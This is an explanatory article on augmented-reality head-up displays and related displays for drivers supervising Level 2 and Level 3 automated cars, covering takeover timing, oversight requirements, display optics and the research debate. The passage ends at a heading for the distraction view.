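# Augmented and virtual reality for drivers who supervise automated cars

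## The driver as supervisor and what meaningful oversight requires

Many cars now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches but still depend on a person in the driving seat. In some, the driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct the car when it makes a mistake. In others, the driver may read or play a game but has to take back the controls when the car signals that it has reached a limit. Both arrangements work only if the driver notices, understands and acts soon enough. Engineers have tried to help by changing what the driver sees. For example, they might draw a frame around each pedestrian the sensors have detected, or a ribbon along the lane the car is about to take.

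Augmented reality adds graphics to the driver's direct view of the road. In cars, the main device for this is the augmented reality head-up display (AR-HUD), which reflects graphics off the windshield so that they appear attached to objects outside. Virtual reality replaces the direct view with a computer-made scene, shown in a headset that covers the eyes. Camera-fed mixed reality also uses a headset that covers the eyes, but cameras relay the surroundings to its screens and software adds graphics to the picture. To the wearer, this can look much like augmented reality. If the display fails, however, a driver using an AR-HUD can still see the road through the windshield, while one wearing a headset that covers the eyes must take it off first.

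### Two supervisory jobs

The standards body SAE International maintains a scale that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Two levels matter here because both still rely on the person in the driving seat as part of their safety design.

In assisted driving (Level 2), the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes rules that many countries use to approve new vehicles. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and states that the driver stays responsible for control and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. According to the regulation, such a system may fail to recognise some conditions and may not comply with every traffic rule in every country, so the driver has to stay involved to compensate. Level 2 systems therefore depend on the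 driver's attention on ordinary trips as well as in emergencies.

In conditionally automated driving (Level 3), the car drives itself within set limits and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers one such system, automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While active, the system performs the driving task and must manage all situations, including failures. It issues a takeover request for planned events, such as a motorway exit, and for unplanned but likely ones, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load fallen from a truck. If the driver does not respond, the system must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", an automatic procedure that can bring the car to a stop.

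The term "supervising driver" is used for both Level 2 and Level 3 drivers, but their jobs have little in common. A Level 2 driver must keep watch for long periods in which nothing goes wrong, and gets no signal when something does. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to keep watch, but must be able to drop another activity and drive competently within seconds. UNECE warns that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and relax their supervision, so the Level 2 job gets harder as the technology improves. Specialists sometimes blur the two roles. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes Level 3 cars as still requiring human supervision, but also notes that the driver need not monitor the journey. The distinction is essential for judging displays. A graphic that helps someone who has just looked up from a phone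 may do nothing for someone who has been staring at the road for an hour, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

### A takeover, step by step

A takeover normally begins with a request to the driver, usually a sound together with a visual message. The driver looks away from the other activity and back to the road, gathers information to rebuild a picture of the traffic, decides what to do, and acts. Experimenters commonly count the action as starting when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10 percent of its travel. The last step is stabilisation, the return to steady manual driving.

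That last step takes longer than the usual reaction-time figures suggest. Gruden and colleagues pooled 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers. The simulated car drove through a town while the driver played a number puzzle on a phone. Four times per trip, a tone and a countdown gave five seconds' warning before a takeover. After the driver took over, the share of time with eyes off the road settled in about two seconds. Pupil width, a rough sign of mental load, settled in six seconds, steering in about eight, and speed in eight to ten. Heart rate took more than ten seconds. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, had not settled by the end of the measurement period.

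The steering and speed figures are hard to interpret because the takeover requests came before crosswalks, at a junction where the driver had to change lanes, at a school and at the final parking place, so drivers had to make part of the movement anyway. The researchers also treated a measure as settled once it no longer differed statistically from later intervals, and that point depends partly on the number of takeovers compared. The finding that drivers had their eyes on the road well before they had the car under steady control is more reliable than the exact times.

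How much time does the driver get? The time budget is the interval between the request and the point at which the driver must have acted. Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, set it at seven seconds and measured it to the potential collision. A car at 120 km/h travels 33.3 metres per second, so a budget $T$ of seven seconds corresponds to

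$$d = vT = 33.3 \times 7 \approx 233 \text{ metres}.$$

This sounds generous, but the driver cannot spend all of it thinking, because braking uses up road too. Suppose that the obstacle is stationary, that the car holds its speed until the driver brakes, and that the driver then brakes at a constant rate $a$ to a standstill. The latest moment to start is

$$t_{\text{latest}} = T - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

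UNECE counts a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid it. Braking at 5 m/s², the driver must start within 3.7 seconds of the request, by which time the car has covered 122 of the 233 metres. Harder braking, at 8 m/s² on a dry road, moves the deadline to 4.9 seconds. Before then, the driver has to look up, understand the traffic situation again and decide what to do. Steering around the obstacle can leave somewhat more time, but only if the driver has also checked whether the next lane is free.

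Gruden and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, in which the warning is long enough to cover both reaction time and stabilisation time. If a driver first acts after 2.5 seconds, which is typical in simulator experiments, and needs another eight to ten to settle, the warning would have to come 350 to 417 metres ahead at 120 km/h. That is more than a driver needs just to stop, since braking hard doesn't require steady steering, but it is closer to what a driver needs to do something other than brake. In earlier work that Gruden and colleagues cite, some drivers pressed the pedal but could do nothing further to prevent a collision. The studies they review also suggest that reaction speed is a poor measure of how well a driver responds. In one, a three-second warning produced the fastest reactions, but a seven-second warning produced the safest. In another, drivers were most aware of the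 situation when they had 16 to 30 seconds of warning.

In an experiment like that of Chen and colleagues, a driver who does not take over within the time budget crashes. On the road, a Level 3 car that complies with the UNECE rule would start its minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver failed to respond, and would brake or swerve by itself if a collision became imminent. Crash rates from simulators that leave out these safeguards probably overstate the danger of a missed takeover request, at least while the automated system is working properly.

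A silent failure is different because the system neither detects nor announces it, so there is no request and no $T$ to put in the formula. For example, a Level 2 car travelling at 120 km/h might mistake a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking and start to drift sideways at half a metre per second. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after 1.7 seconds, or 57 metres. The driver can respond only after noticing the drift, and by then some of those 1.7 seconds have passed. At Level 3, UNECE provides for the system to check itself continuously for failures, but if the check misses a fault, nobody in the car has the job of catching it, because the driver is allowed to look elsewhere.

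### Knowing what is going on

Displays are mostly designed to help the driver rebuild a picture of the surrounding traffic, which researchers describe as situation awareness. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. The first is perception of what is nearby, such as a van in the left lane. The second is comprehension of what it means, which here is that the van is gaining on the car and the lane is not free. The third is projection of what will happen next, such as the van being alongside in about three seconds.

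Designers use Endsley's three levels directly. Chen and colleagues matched them to the three parts of a takeover message, which told the driver that a takeover was necessary, then why, then which manoeuvre to make. The third part matches only loosely, because Endsley's third level is predicting what will happen next, and an arrow to the right is an instruction. A driver can follow the arrow without knowing what the van is about to do. This matters for supervision because the arrow comes from the same automated system whose judgement the driver is there to check.

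Researchers have two usual ways of measuring situation awareness. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the driver cannot predict, blanks the screens and puts questions. Where was the nearest vehicle? Was it closing? Could you have changed lanes? The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's own record. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) works by self-report after the drive. In its common form the driver rates ten aspects of the experience from 1 to 7, in three groups: the demand that the situation made on attention ($D$), the attention the driver had to supply ($S$), and how well the driver understood the situation ($U$). The score is

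$$SA = U - (D - S).$$

SART ratings and freeze questions can disagree for reasons besides noise, because drivers cannot rate what they do not know they missed. A driver who never saw a cyclist may rate understanding at 17 out of 21, demand at 9 and supply at 20, for a respectable SART score of 28 (17 − 9 + 20), and then get the cyclist question wrong in a freeze. The SART score also rises when a scene feels easier. If a display lowers the demand rating from 9 to 6, the score climbs to 31 even though the driver knows no more about the road.

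SAGAT tests what a driver can recall with the screens off, so it may undervalue a display that spares the driver from having to remember. The results will also favor the display if the experimenter asks mostly about objects that it highlighted. A fair test has to include objects that the system failed to mark, because those are the ones for which the car needs a supervisor. Neither method establishes that the driver would have acted well.

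### What makes oversight meaningful

A driver can be legally in charge yet unable to affect what happens. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, usefully tries to specify what a human overseer needs. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of July 2026) lists what the design of a high-risk system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular situation, and to intervene or stop the system in a safe state.

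These requirements do not apply directly to type-approved cars, however. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the exemption. If a high-risk system belongs to a product covered by one of the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's main regulations on vehicle approval, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. But under Article 109, which has applied since 27 July 2026, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed technical rules for AI safety components under its vehicle safety regulation.

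Two details weaken the link further. The Act places its duties towards overseers on the "deployer" of a system, and a private person on a private trip does not count as one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the latest amendments, also states in a recital that systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. A carmaker that presents its windshield graphics as a convenience might therefore keep them outside even the indirect reference. So Article 14 is useful here as a statement of what oversight involves, not as a rule that a private car has to meet.

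In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. A car that keeps driving at the speed limit past a school while children are coming out fails this condition, even if its driver could have braked. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

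This account of meaningful human control covers more than driver oversight. An engineer might satisfy the tracing condition where the driver does not, and a car could in principle be under meaningful human control with nobody watching the road. The account also shows what is wrong with an arrangement that Level 2 invites, in which the law holds a driver responsible for a crash even though the driver lacked the capacity that would justify it. For example, the driver might have had only half a second to discover that the car had misread a lane marking.

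Oversight is meaningful, in the narrower sense that applies to a driver, when the driver has the information, understanding, time and authority to change the outcome. Three of these conditions come fairly directly from Article 14. Information corresponds to the ability to monitor the system and detect anomalies. It has to cover both the road and the car's behaviour, since an anomaly is often a mismatch between the two. Understanding, which the tracing condition also supports, corresponds to knowing the system's limits, reading its output correctly and resisting the tendency to over-rely on it. Authority corresponds to the power to override and stop the system.

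The list in Article 14(4) does not include time, perhaps because its drafters had in mind systems that produce recommendations for someone to consider, or machines with a stop button. For a car, time has to be a separate condition. At 120 km/h, a driver with perfect information and a working brake pedal will still fail to stop for an obstacle if they understand the danger in the fifth second but needed to start braking in the fourth.

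Displays help with some of these conditions more than others. They can supply information directly and may improve understanding. They can give the driver more time if they help the driver grasp the scene sooner or notice an unannounced fault earlier. They add almost nothing to the driver's authority, which depends on the controls and the rules. Both UNECE regulations already preserve the driver's ability to override the system at any moment.

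The conditions can also conflict. In one version of the display that Chen and colleagues studied, the message appeared in stages, with the recommended manoeuvre shown three seconds after the request. Their participants watched city scenes on a monitor and never had to drive. If a car would reach a stationary obstacle seven seconds after the request and can brake at 5 m/s², a driver at 50 km/h would have 2.6 seconds after the last stage before having to brake, and a driver at 120 km/h would have 0.7 seconds.

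## How a car can show the driver what it perceives

To show the driver a frame around a pedestrian, a car has to find the pedestrian, work out where the frame belongs from the driver's point of view, and display it there, all within a fraction of a second. Any of these steps can fail, and the driver sees only the result.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to windshield

Suppose a Level 2 car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 50 metres ahead.

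The first step is detection, in which software searches each camera picture for people and other objects and returns a position, a label and a confidence score for each one. Cameras are cheap and good at telling a pedestrian from a post, but poor at measuring distance. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives accurate depth but costs more and degrades in heavy rain or fog. Radar works in all weather but picks up little detail. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles and Vehicle Automation* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) therefore recommends combining the sensors into a single model of the surroundings. The designer still has to choose a cut-off score below which the software discards a detection. With a cut-off of 0.5, the display draws the same crisp frame around a pedestrian who scores 0.52 as around one who scores 0.98, and no frame around one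 who scores 0.48.

The software then links detections from successive pictures into a track, which yields the pedestrian's speed and direction and keeps the frame from flickering when a single detection fails. But if the software waits for three detections in a row at 30 pictures a second, the frame appears 67 milliseconds later than it would after a single detection. And if the software keeps the track alive while a parked van hides the pedestrian, the frame may surround a spot that the person has already left.

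The software uses the track to predict where the pedestrian will go. In *The Windshield as a Display*, Sun and Venkatasubramanya give the example of predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross. They work at Harman, which sells AR-HUD software, and they advise showing only what helps with the immediate driving decision. That makes sense for someone driving, because a busy street contains dozens of tracked objects. But a supervising driver may want to know that the car has detected the pedestrian at the kerb well before anyone has to make a decision.

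Once the software has selected the pedestrian, it has to place the graphic so that it lines up from where the driver is sitting. Let the driver's eyes be at sideways position $e$, the pedestrian at sideways position $X$ and distance $Z$ ahead, and the display's image at distance $D$. The line from the eyes to the pedestrian crosses the image at

$$x = e + (X - e)\frac{D}{Z}.$$

Because $e$ appears in the formula, the right place for the graphic changes when the driver moves. If the driver leans sideways by $\delta$ and the software does not redraw the graphic, it slips off the pedestrian by an angle (in radians) of about

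$$\varepsilon \approx \delta\left(\frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{Z}\right).$$

If a driver leans 5 centimetres, an image that appears 10 metres away moves out of line with a pedestrian 50 metres away by 0.23 degrees, or 0.2 metres at the pedestrian. An image that appears 3 metres away moves out of line by 0.9 degrees, or 0.8 metres, which is enough to miss the person altogether. Some systems therefore track the driver's eyes with a camera. According to Vezzani and colleagues, the calibration also has to account for the curve of the windshield and the distance between the driver's pupils.

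The software also has to layer graphics and real objects correctly. If a pedestrian walks in front of a navigation arrow, Sun and Venkatasubramanya explain, the software must cut away the part of the arrow that the person should cover. Otherwise the arrow seems to float between the driver and the pedestrian.

A driver therefore can't easily tell why a pedestrian is unmarked. The sensors may have missed the person, or the score may have fallen below the cut-off. The designer may have decided to leave stationary pedestrians unmarked, or the person may be outside the area that the display can reach. The software may also have withdrawn its graphics because the data were poor. Sun and Venkatasubramanya recommend that, as a fail-safe, the display replace complex overlays with simple warning symbols when uncertainty grows too large. This avoids misleading the driver with a wrong graphic, but a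 driver who doesn't know the rule could take a suddenly empty windshield to mean that the road is clear, when the car's perception has just become worse.

### How the light reaches the driver

A head-up display reflects an image off the windshield so that it seems to lie beyond the glass, just as a street reflected in a shop window seems to lie behind the window. According to Audi's *Augmented reality head-up display*, the Q4 e-tron uses a very bright liquid crystal display deep in the dashboard. Two flat mirrors send its light to a large concave mirror, which directs it to the windshield and from there into the driver's eyes. Other cars replace the liquid crystal display with a chip that has more than a million tiny tilting mirrors.

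The concave mirror magnifies the picture and makes it appear much farther away than the windshield. The distance from the driver's eyes to this apparent picture is called the virtual image distance. A driver watching the road has to refocus less to read an image at 10 metres than one at 1 metre. *Automotive Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays* (Zhou, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) recommends a virtual image distance of more than 10 metres, and ideally more than 20. But a flat image at one fixed distance cannot match both a pedestrian at 50 metres and a car at 15. The driver's eyes may turn inward by the amount that suits one distance while focusing at another, which can cause eye strain and errors in judging depth.

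The driver sees the whole picture only while both eyes are inside a small region called the eyebox. Zhou and colleagues put its usual minimum size at about 90 millimetres wide and 60 high. Human eyes are about 65 millimetres apart, so a driver centred in an eyebox of that size can move only about 12 millimetres to either side before one eye starts to lose the picture. Carmakers can enlarge the eyebox or move the image to follow the eyes.

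The windshield's inner and outer surfaces each reflect the image, and the second reflection appears as a faint ghost beside the first. To make the two reflections coincide, manufacturers put a plastic wedge between the panes, slightly thicker at the top than at the bottom. According to Sun and Venkatasubramanya, this works only over a limited height, and ordinary wedges are no longer enough for large displays. Zhou and colleagues note that ghosting almost disappears when the image is far enough away. A replacement windshield also has to suit the display. Mihalascu, in *How Does A Head-Up Display Actually Work?*, cites owners who complained online of blurred or double images after a windshield replacement, though such complaints don't show how common the problem is. Doubling is worse for a frame than for a speed reading, because the driver cannot tell which copy of the frame is in the right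 place.

Bright sunlight can wash out the graphics. It can also travel backwards along the display's light path to the concave mirror, which concentrates it on the projector. This is why the supplier Valeo advertises tolerance of "sunload" in *Head-up Displays*. At night, a liquid crystal display's backlight leaks through the dark parts of the picture and can leave a dim rectangle over the road.

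Polarised sunglasses can dim a head-up display for a related reason. A slanted windshield reflects horizontally polarised light most strongly, so much of the display's light reaches the driver in that form. The sunglasses block this light because they are made to cut glare from wet roads, which is also horizontally polarised. Drivers' reports vary, as Mihalascu notes, and the effect depends on the projector, the glass and the sunglasses. A supervising driver could mistake a display that is too dim to see for one that has nothing to mark.

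Enlarging the picture makes most of these problems harder to solve. Sun and Venkatasubramanya estimate that the light required grows almost in proportion to the area of the picture and to the size of the eyebox, so a display twice as wide and twice as high, with an eyebox twice as large, needs about eight times the light. It also needs larger mirrors, which must fit in the same space behind the dashboard. Zhou and colleagues see waveguides as a solution. These are thin plates that trap light by internal reflection and release it gradually over a wide area. One laboratory waveguide system produced a picture measuring 24 by 12.6 degrees, but uneven brightness and colour errors remain obstacles.

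### How much of the road the display covers

A display that is $\theta$ degrees wide covers a strip of road at distance $d$ whose width is

$$w = 2d\tan\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

A display 15 degrees wide covers 13 metres at a distance of 50 metres, enough for three lanes and both pavements. At 10 metres it covers only 2.6 metres, less than a single lane. If the pedestrian at the kerb is standing 2.4 metres to the right of the driver's straight-ahead line, the frame reaches the edge of the display and disappears when the pedestrian is 18 metres away, 1.3 seconds before a car at 50 km/h would draw level. With a display 10 degrees wide, which Zhou and colleagues give as typical, the frame disappears at 27 metres. A picture 5 degrees high can fit a person 1.75 metres tall from head to foot only at 20 metres or more.

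A person standing at the kerb is perhaps the easy case. Suppose instead that the pedestrian walks straight across the road at speed $u$, on course to be hit by a car travelling at speed $v$. The distance along the road and the distance across it then shrink in proportion, so the driver sees the pedestrian at a constant angle $\varphi$ from straight ahead:

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{u}{v}.$$

A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second into the path of a car at 50 km/h appears 6.2 degrees to the side of straight ahead. A 15-degree display, which reaches 7.5 degrees to each side, can mark this pedestrian. A 10-degree display reaches only 5 degrees to each side, so the pedestrian remains outside it practically until the collision. A 10-degree display can mark someone walking into the car's path only if the car is going faster than about 62 km/h, and a 15-degree display only above about 41 km/h.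 Zhou and colleagues argue for at least 20 degrees, so that the picture covers the car's own lane and half a lane on each side. That would lower the minimum speed for marking pedestrians to 31 km/h. A cyclist crossing at 18 km/h in front of a car at 50 km/h would appear 20 degrees to the side, still far outside the 10 degrees that such a display reaches.

Current augmented-reality head-up displays (AR-HUDs) are much better suited to marking the vehicle ahead on a motorway than people crossing in a town. A designer can put an arrow at the edge of the picture to point to someone outside it, but the driver then has to look over and work out which person the arrow refers to.

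### Why a late graphic lands in the wrong place

Suppose that 100 milliseconds pass between the moment a camera records the pedestrian and the moment the graphic reaches the driver's eyes. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, it has turned by 1 degree in the meantime. At 50 metres, the graphic is therefore off by

$$50 \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 0.9 \text{ metres}.$$

A person is about half a metre wide, so the frame misses the pedestrian and may surround someone else. The pedestrian's own movement matters much less, since someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers only 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Sun and Venkatasubramanya report a total delay of less than 50 milliseconds for Harman's software. A delay of 50 milliseconds would still put the frame 0.4 metres off in the same turn.

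Engineers can compensate for most of the car's movement in a steady turn by predicting it. In the Q4 e-tron, the software redraws the graphics 60 times a second and uses the latest data to predict where the car will be when the light reaches the driver. It also estimates the car's vertical movement, and Audi describes a final "shake compensation" a few milliseconds before the picture appears. Prediction works worst when the car's movement changes suddenly, such as when it starts to swerve or hits a pothole. A sudden swerve is also a moment when a supervising driver badly needs to know what the car is responding to.

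Vertical errors are especially troublesome for graphics that are supposed to lie on the road. From an eye height of 1.3 metres, a point on the road 50 metres ahead is only 1.5 degrees below the horizon. If the front of the car dips or rises and a graphic meant for that point appears half a degree too high, it seems to lie 75 metres ahead. A braking point or the end of a planned path would then appear 25 metres too far away.

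A driver who judges the car's perception by how well the graphics fit is partly judging the display. The delay, the head tracking and the optics affect only the picture, not the measurements that the automated system steers by, so a badly placed frame doesn't mean that the car has the pedestrian in the wrong place. A graphic can also fit neatly over an object that the car has misidentified.

### What each kind of graphic lets the driver check

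The simplest perception overlay is the bounding box, a rectangle around each detected object. It shows the driver that the car has detected something there and sometimes, through its colour or a label, how the car has classified it. It does not show whether the car will give way, and it may cover part of the person it marks. Vezzani and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing the box with a virtual shadow on the road almost tripled the rate at which people correctly interpreted a pedestrian's movements, possibly because a shadow leaves visible the body, which people use to predict where someone is going.

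Coloured segmentation assigns every part of the scene to a category, such as road, vehicle or person. It can reveal mistakes that a box would hide. If the colour for "road" spreads over part of the pavement, an attentive driver can see that the car has misjudged the edge of the road. But segmentation needs a display that spans most of the view to be useful, and the colour covers much of what the driver needs to look at. The risk of clutter and missed hazards is serious enough to discuss separately.

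A planned-path overlay is a ribbon showing the path the car has planned from what it perceives. If the car mistakes a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking, boxes around other vehicles would look normal, but a ribbon that bends towards the neighbouring lane could reveal the mistake before the car starts to drift. The planned path is therefore probably the most useful graphic for catching a steering error in advance, provided that the driver is looking and the ribbon shows the path the controller will follow. A navigation arrow, by contrast, marks the route to the destination and may come mostly from a map, so it is little evidence that the car has perceived the junction correctly.

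A display can show how confident the car is about a single object, for example with a frame that fades as the confidence score drops, or about its perception as a whole, for example with lane lines that change colour when detection becomes unreliable. A pedestrian whom the car has not detected has no score and so gets no mark, but a mark for the whole system could still warn the driver that fog has degraded the sensors. Either kind of mark is useful only if the underlying scores are well calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Even then, the marks may not lead drivers to rely on the car appropriately.

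Text or speech can give a reason, such as "slowing for a pedestrian on the right", which a frame cannot. Speech also works when the driver is looking elsewhere. But at about 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say, more than half of the seven-second time budget in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. And if a separate program composes the sentence after the event, the reason it gives for braking may be plausible but wrong.

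### Where to show it

Dashboard and console screens have the most room. Tesla's cars, for example, show a moving model of the surrounding lanes, vehicles and pedestrians on a central screen. The model can include traffic behind and beside the car, which windshield graphics can't overlay because it is outside the view ahead, and it doesn't need to be aligned with the driver's eyes. But drivers have to look away from the road and then match the small model to the real scene. Omissions are also hard to notice, because drivers have to compare the model with their memory of the road.

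A plain head-up display shows symbols such as the speed, a warning triangle or a takeover request in a fixed place. It cannot point to a pedestrian, but delay and head movement do little harm because the symbols don't have to line up with the scene. With an augmented-reality head-up display (AR-HUD), the driver doesn't have to match symbols to the scene, but only within the display's narrow field of view.

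A full-windshield display would remove that limit. Vezzani and colleagues reviewed 117 studies and found that researchers explore such displays mainly in simulation because the hardware is immature. BMW's Panoramic Vision runs across the full width of the windshield, but according to BMW Group's *Pioneering technology meets pure driving pleasure* (2025), BMW projects it onto a black printed strip, so the driver cannot see the road through it.

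Glasses could put graphics wherever the wearer looks, but the software then has to separate the movement of the head from the movement of the car. In *Blending the Worlds*, Schramm, Otto and colleagues (2025) had 38 people wear camera-fed headsets in a moving car to show them points of interest outside. They designed the system for passengers and had to deal with errors in position. Mercedes-Benz's *Visions of the future* presents AR glasses for drivers as an idea for later.

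### What production cars display

Some carmakers give the size of their displays in degrees, and others give the diagonal of an equivalent television. Either can be converted to the other if the maker also gives the image distance. TechPlugged's *Augmented reality head-up display (AR-HUD)* reproduces Mercedes-Benz's figures for the S-Class, which are 10 by 5 degrees, an image distance of 10 metres and a diagonal of 77 inches. These figures agree exactly. Audi gives a diagonal of 70 inches at roughly 10 metres for the Q4 e-tron, and Volkswagen gives 1.8 metres at about 10 metres for the ID.3 and ID.4. If these pictures have the same proportions as the S-Class's, both are about 9 degrees wide.

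Audi says the newer A6 e-tron has an 88-inch image that tilts forward, so that graphics seem to float up to 200 metres away. The tilt improves the impression of depth but does not widen the view. Audi does not state the image's distance, but at 10 metres, 88 inches would correspond to about 11 degrees. The Chinese company Huawei supplies the AR-HUD in the Aito M9. Smart Auto Club's *问界M9正式发布,华为AR-HUD细节盘点* reports the specification from the launch as 13 by 5 degrees, with a 75-inch image 8.5 metres away that follows the driver's eyes. Those figures do not quite match, since 13 by 5 degrees at that distance would be 82 inches.

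| Display | Size as stated | Road width covered at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class (TechPlugged) | 10° × 5° | 8.7 m |
| Volkswagen ID.3 and ID.4 (Volkswagen) | 1.8 m diagonal at about 10 m | about 8 m |
| Audi Q4 e-tron (Audi) | 70 inches at about 10 m | about 8 m |
| Audi A6 e-tron (Audi) | 88 inches, distance not stated | about 10 m, if the image is at 10 m |
| Aito M9, launch version (Smart Auto Club) | 13° × 5° | 11.4 m |

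BMW's new iX3, which went on sale in 2026, is a car for supervising drivers in the strict sense, because its motorway assistant lets them take their hands off the wheel for long periods. Its optional 3D Head-Up Display shows navigation and automated-driving graphics that appear to lie on the road, according to BMW Group's *The start of a new era. The new BMW iX3*, which does not give a field of view. Newer displays are not always larger than earlier ones. Mercedes-Benz gives a size of only 23.1 inches at about 4 metres for the optional display with augmented navigation in its VLE. In China the technology is also moving beyond expensive options. The Yijing X9 has a Huawei AR-HUD as standard on every version, according to Internet Info Agency's *Yijing X9 Standard with Huawei Qiankun Vehicle Light System* (2026).

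Wider displays are in development. Sun and Venkatasubramanya report that most current prototypes are 10 to 15 degrees wide, and they consider 12 degrees a practical compromise. LG has a module that covers 25 by 7 degrees and takes up about 15 litres, but MotorBox reports that it is a pilot project and that no production car has been announced for it.

In the Volkswagen display, two green lines appear when the driver switches on lane keeping, and a lane marking turns orange if the car approaches it without indicating. While the car is controlling its distance from the vehicle ahead, a coloured stripe marks that vehicle. Arrows at junctions show where to turn. Audi describes much the same graphics for the Q4 e-tron. Mercedes-Benz mentions turning points, house numbers and traffic lights outside the driver's line of sight, along with information from the assistance systems.

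Of these, the stripe is the most useful for supervision. If a driver is closing in on a stationary car and no stripe appears, the system may not have recognised it, and the driver has a reason to brake. But neither Audi nor Volkswagen describes a frame around every detected pedestrian. The software would not draw the pedestrian at the kerb, even if the car had detected the person perfectly.

It is also hard to tell how well the graphics line up. Vezzani and colleagues left the Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz systems out of their review because they could not assess them rigorously from public information, and they consider fully aligned AR-HUDs uncommon in mass-produced cars. That may be somewhat harsh on Volkswagen, which says its software positions the symbols to fit the surroundings and stabilises them against the car's movements. But judging the alignment would require a measured error in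 degrees, which neither Volkswagen nor Audi gives in these accounts.

Several kinds of windshield graphics still exist only in research prototypes: boxes around all nearby road users across the full view, coloured segmentation, symbols for a pedestrian's predicted intention, and marks for the reliability of the automation. A 2022 systematic review, *Augmented Reality for Vehicle-Driver Communication*, lists 31 articles that tested augmented reality designs on users. Only two showed the reliability of the automation. Twenty-one showed the graphics on a windshield display, and only seven used an optical head-up display of the kind that cars have. Six of those seven concerned manual driving, and the seventh did not specify a level of automation. The review also found that the displays typically worked without errors, so most participants never encountered a missing or misplaced box.

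## Three views of augmented and virtual reality for supervising drivers

Researchers disagree about whether augmented and virtual reality displays help drivers supervise automated cars, and much of the argument comes from older work on autopilots and industrial plants. The feedback view holds that drivers supervise badly because they cannot see what the car has detected or is about to do, and that an overlay can show them. The distraction view holds that the overlay draws attention away from the road, blocks part of the driver's view and makes the car look more capable than it is. The vigilance view holds that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, whatever it shows them, so a better display will not solve the problem.

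### The feedback view

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that people blame automation for accidents caused by a lack of feedback. One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power from its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the imbalance until it could correct no further, and the plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the cause. With the autopilot flying, nothing drew their attention to the corrections.

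Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, apply similar reasoning to Level 2 cars. They point out that most explanations of a car's decisions assume the car has perceived the scene correctly, which is often untrue in a silent failure. They therefore want to show the driver both the objects the car has detected and its planned path. If the path runs through a pedestrian who has not been framed as a detected object, the driver can see the mistake coming even though the system has raised no alarm.

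The path in their design extends three to five seconds ahead, which is 42 to 69 metres at 50 km/h. Suppose the driver notices the conflict as soon as the end of the path reaches a person standing in the lane. To stop in time when braking at 5 m/s², the driver has to start within 1.6 to 3.6 seconds. At 120 km/h, a three-second path is only 100 metres long, and the car needs 111 metres to stop. The idea therefore works better in towns, although current AR-HUDs are too narrow to mark many of the people a driver needs to notice there.

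Vezzani and colleagues add that a graphic attached to the object it refers to keeps the driver's eyes on the road and makes its meaning clear. Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, would go further and guide the driver's eyes. They worry that a driver who takes over in a hurry will fixate on one object and miss a second hazard or an escape route. In their proposal, a camera would track where the driver is looking, and the windshield would show a series of cues leading from there to the hazard, passing anything else that matters for the decision. They have not built the system, and it relies on a separate program to detect anything abnormal in the scene. It could help with an object that the car cannot identify, provided the car has detected it.

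Norman conceded that pilots can miss information that is right in front of them. The 747's autopilot physically turned the control wheel, and the pilots didn't notice. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well. A missing frame on a windshield may be just as easy to overlook as a slowly turning wheel.

Much of the supporting research also concerns people who are steering, and a display that helps them may not help someone who is watching the car steer. Vezzani and colleagues group Levels 0 to 2 into a single role, the "active driver", who performs the whole driving task.

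### The distraction view

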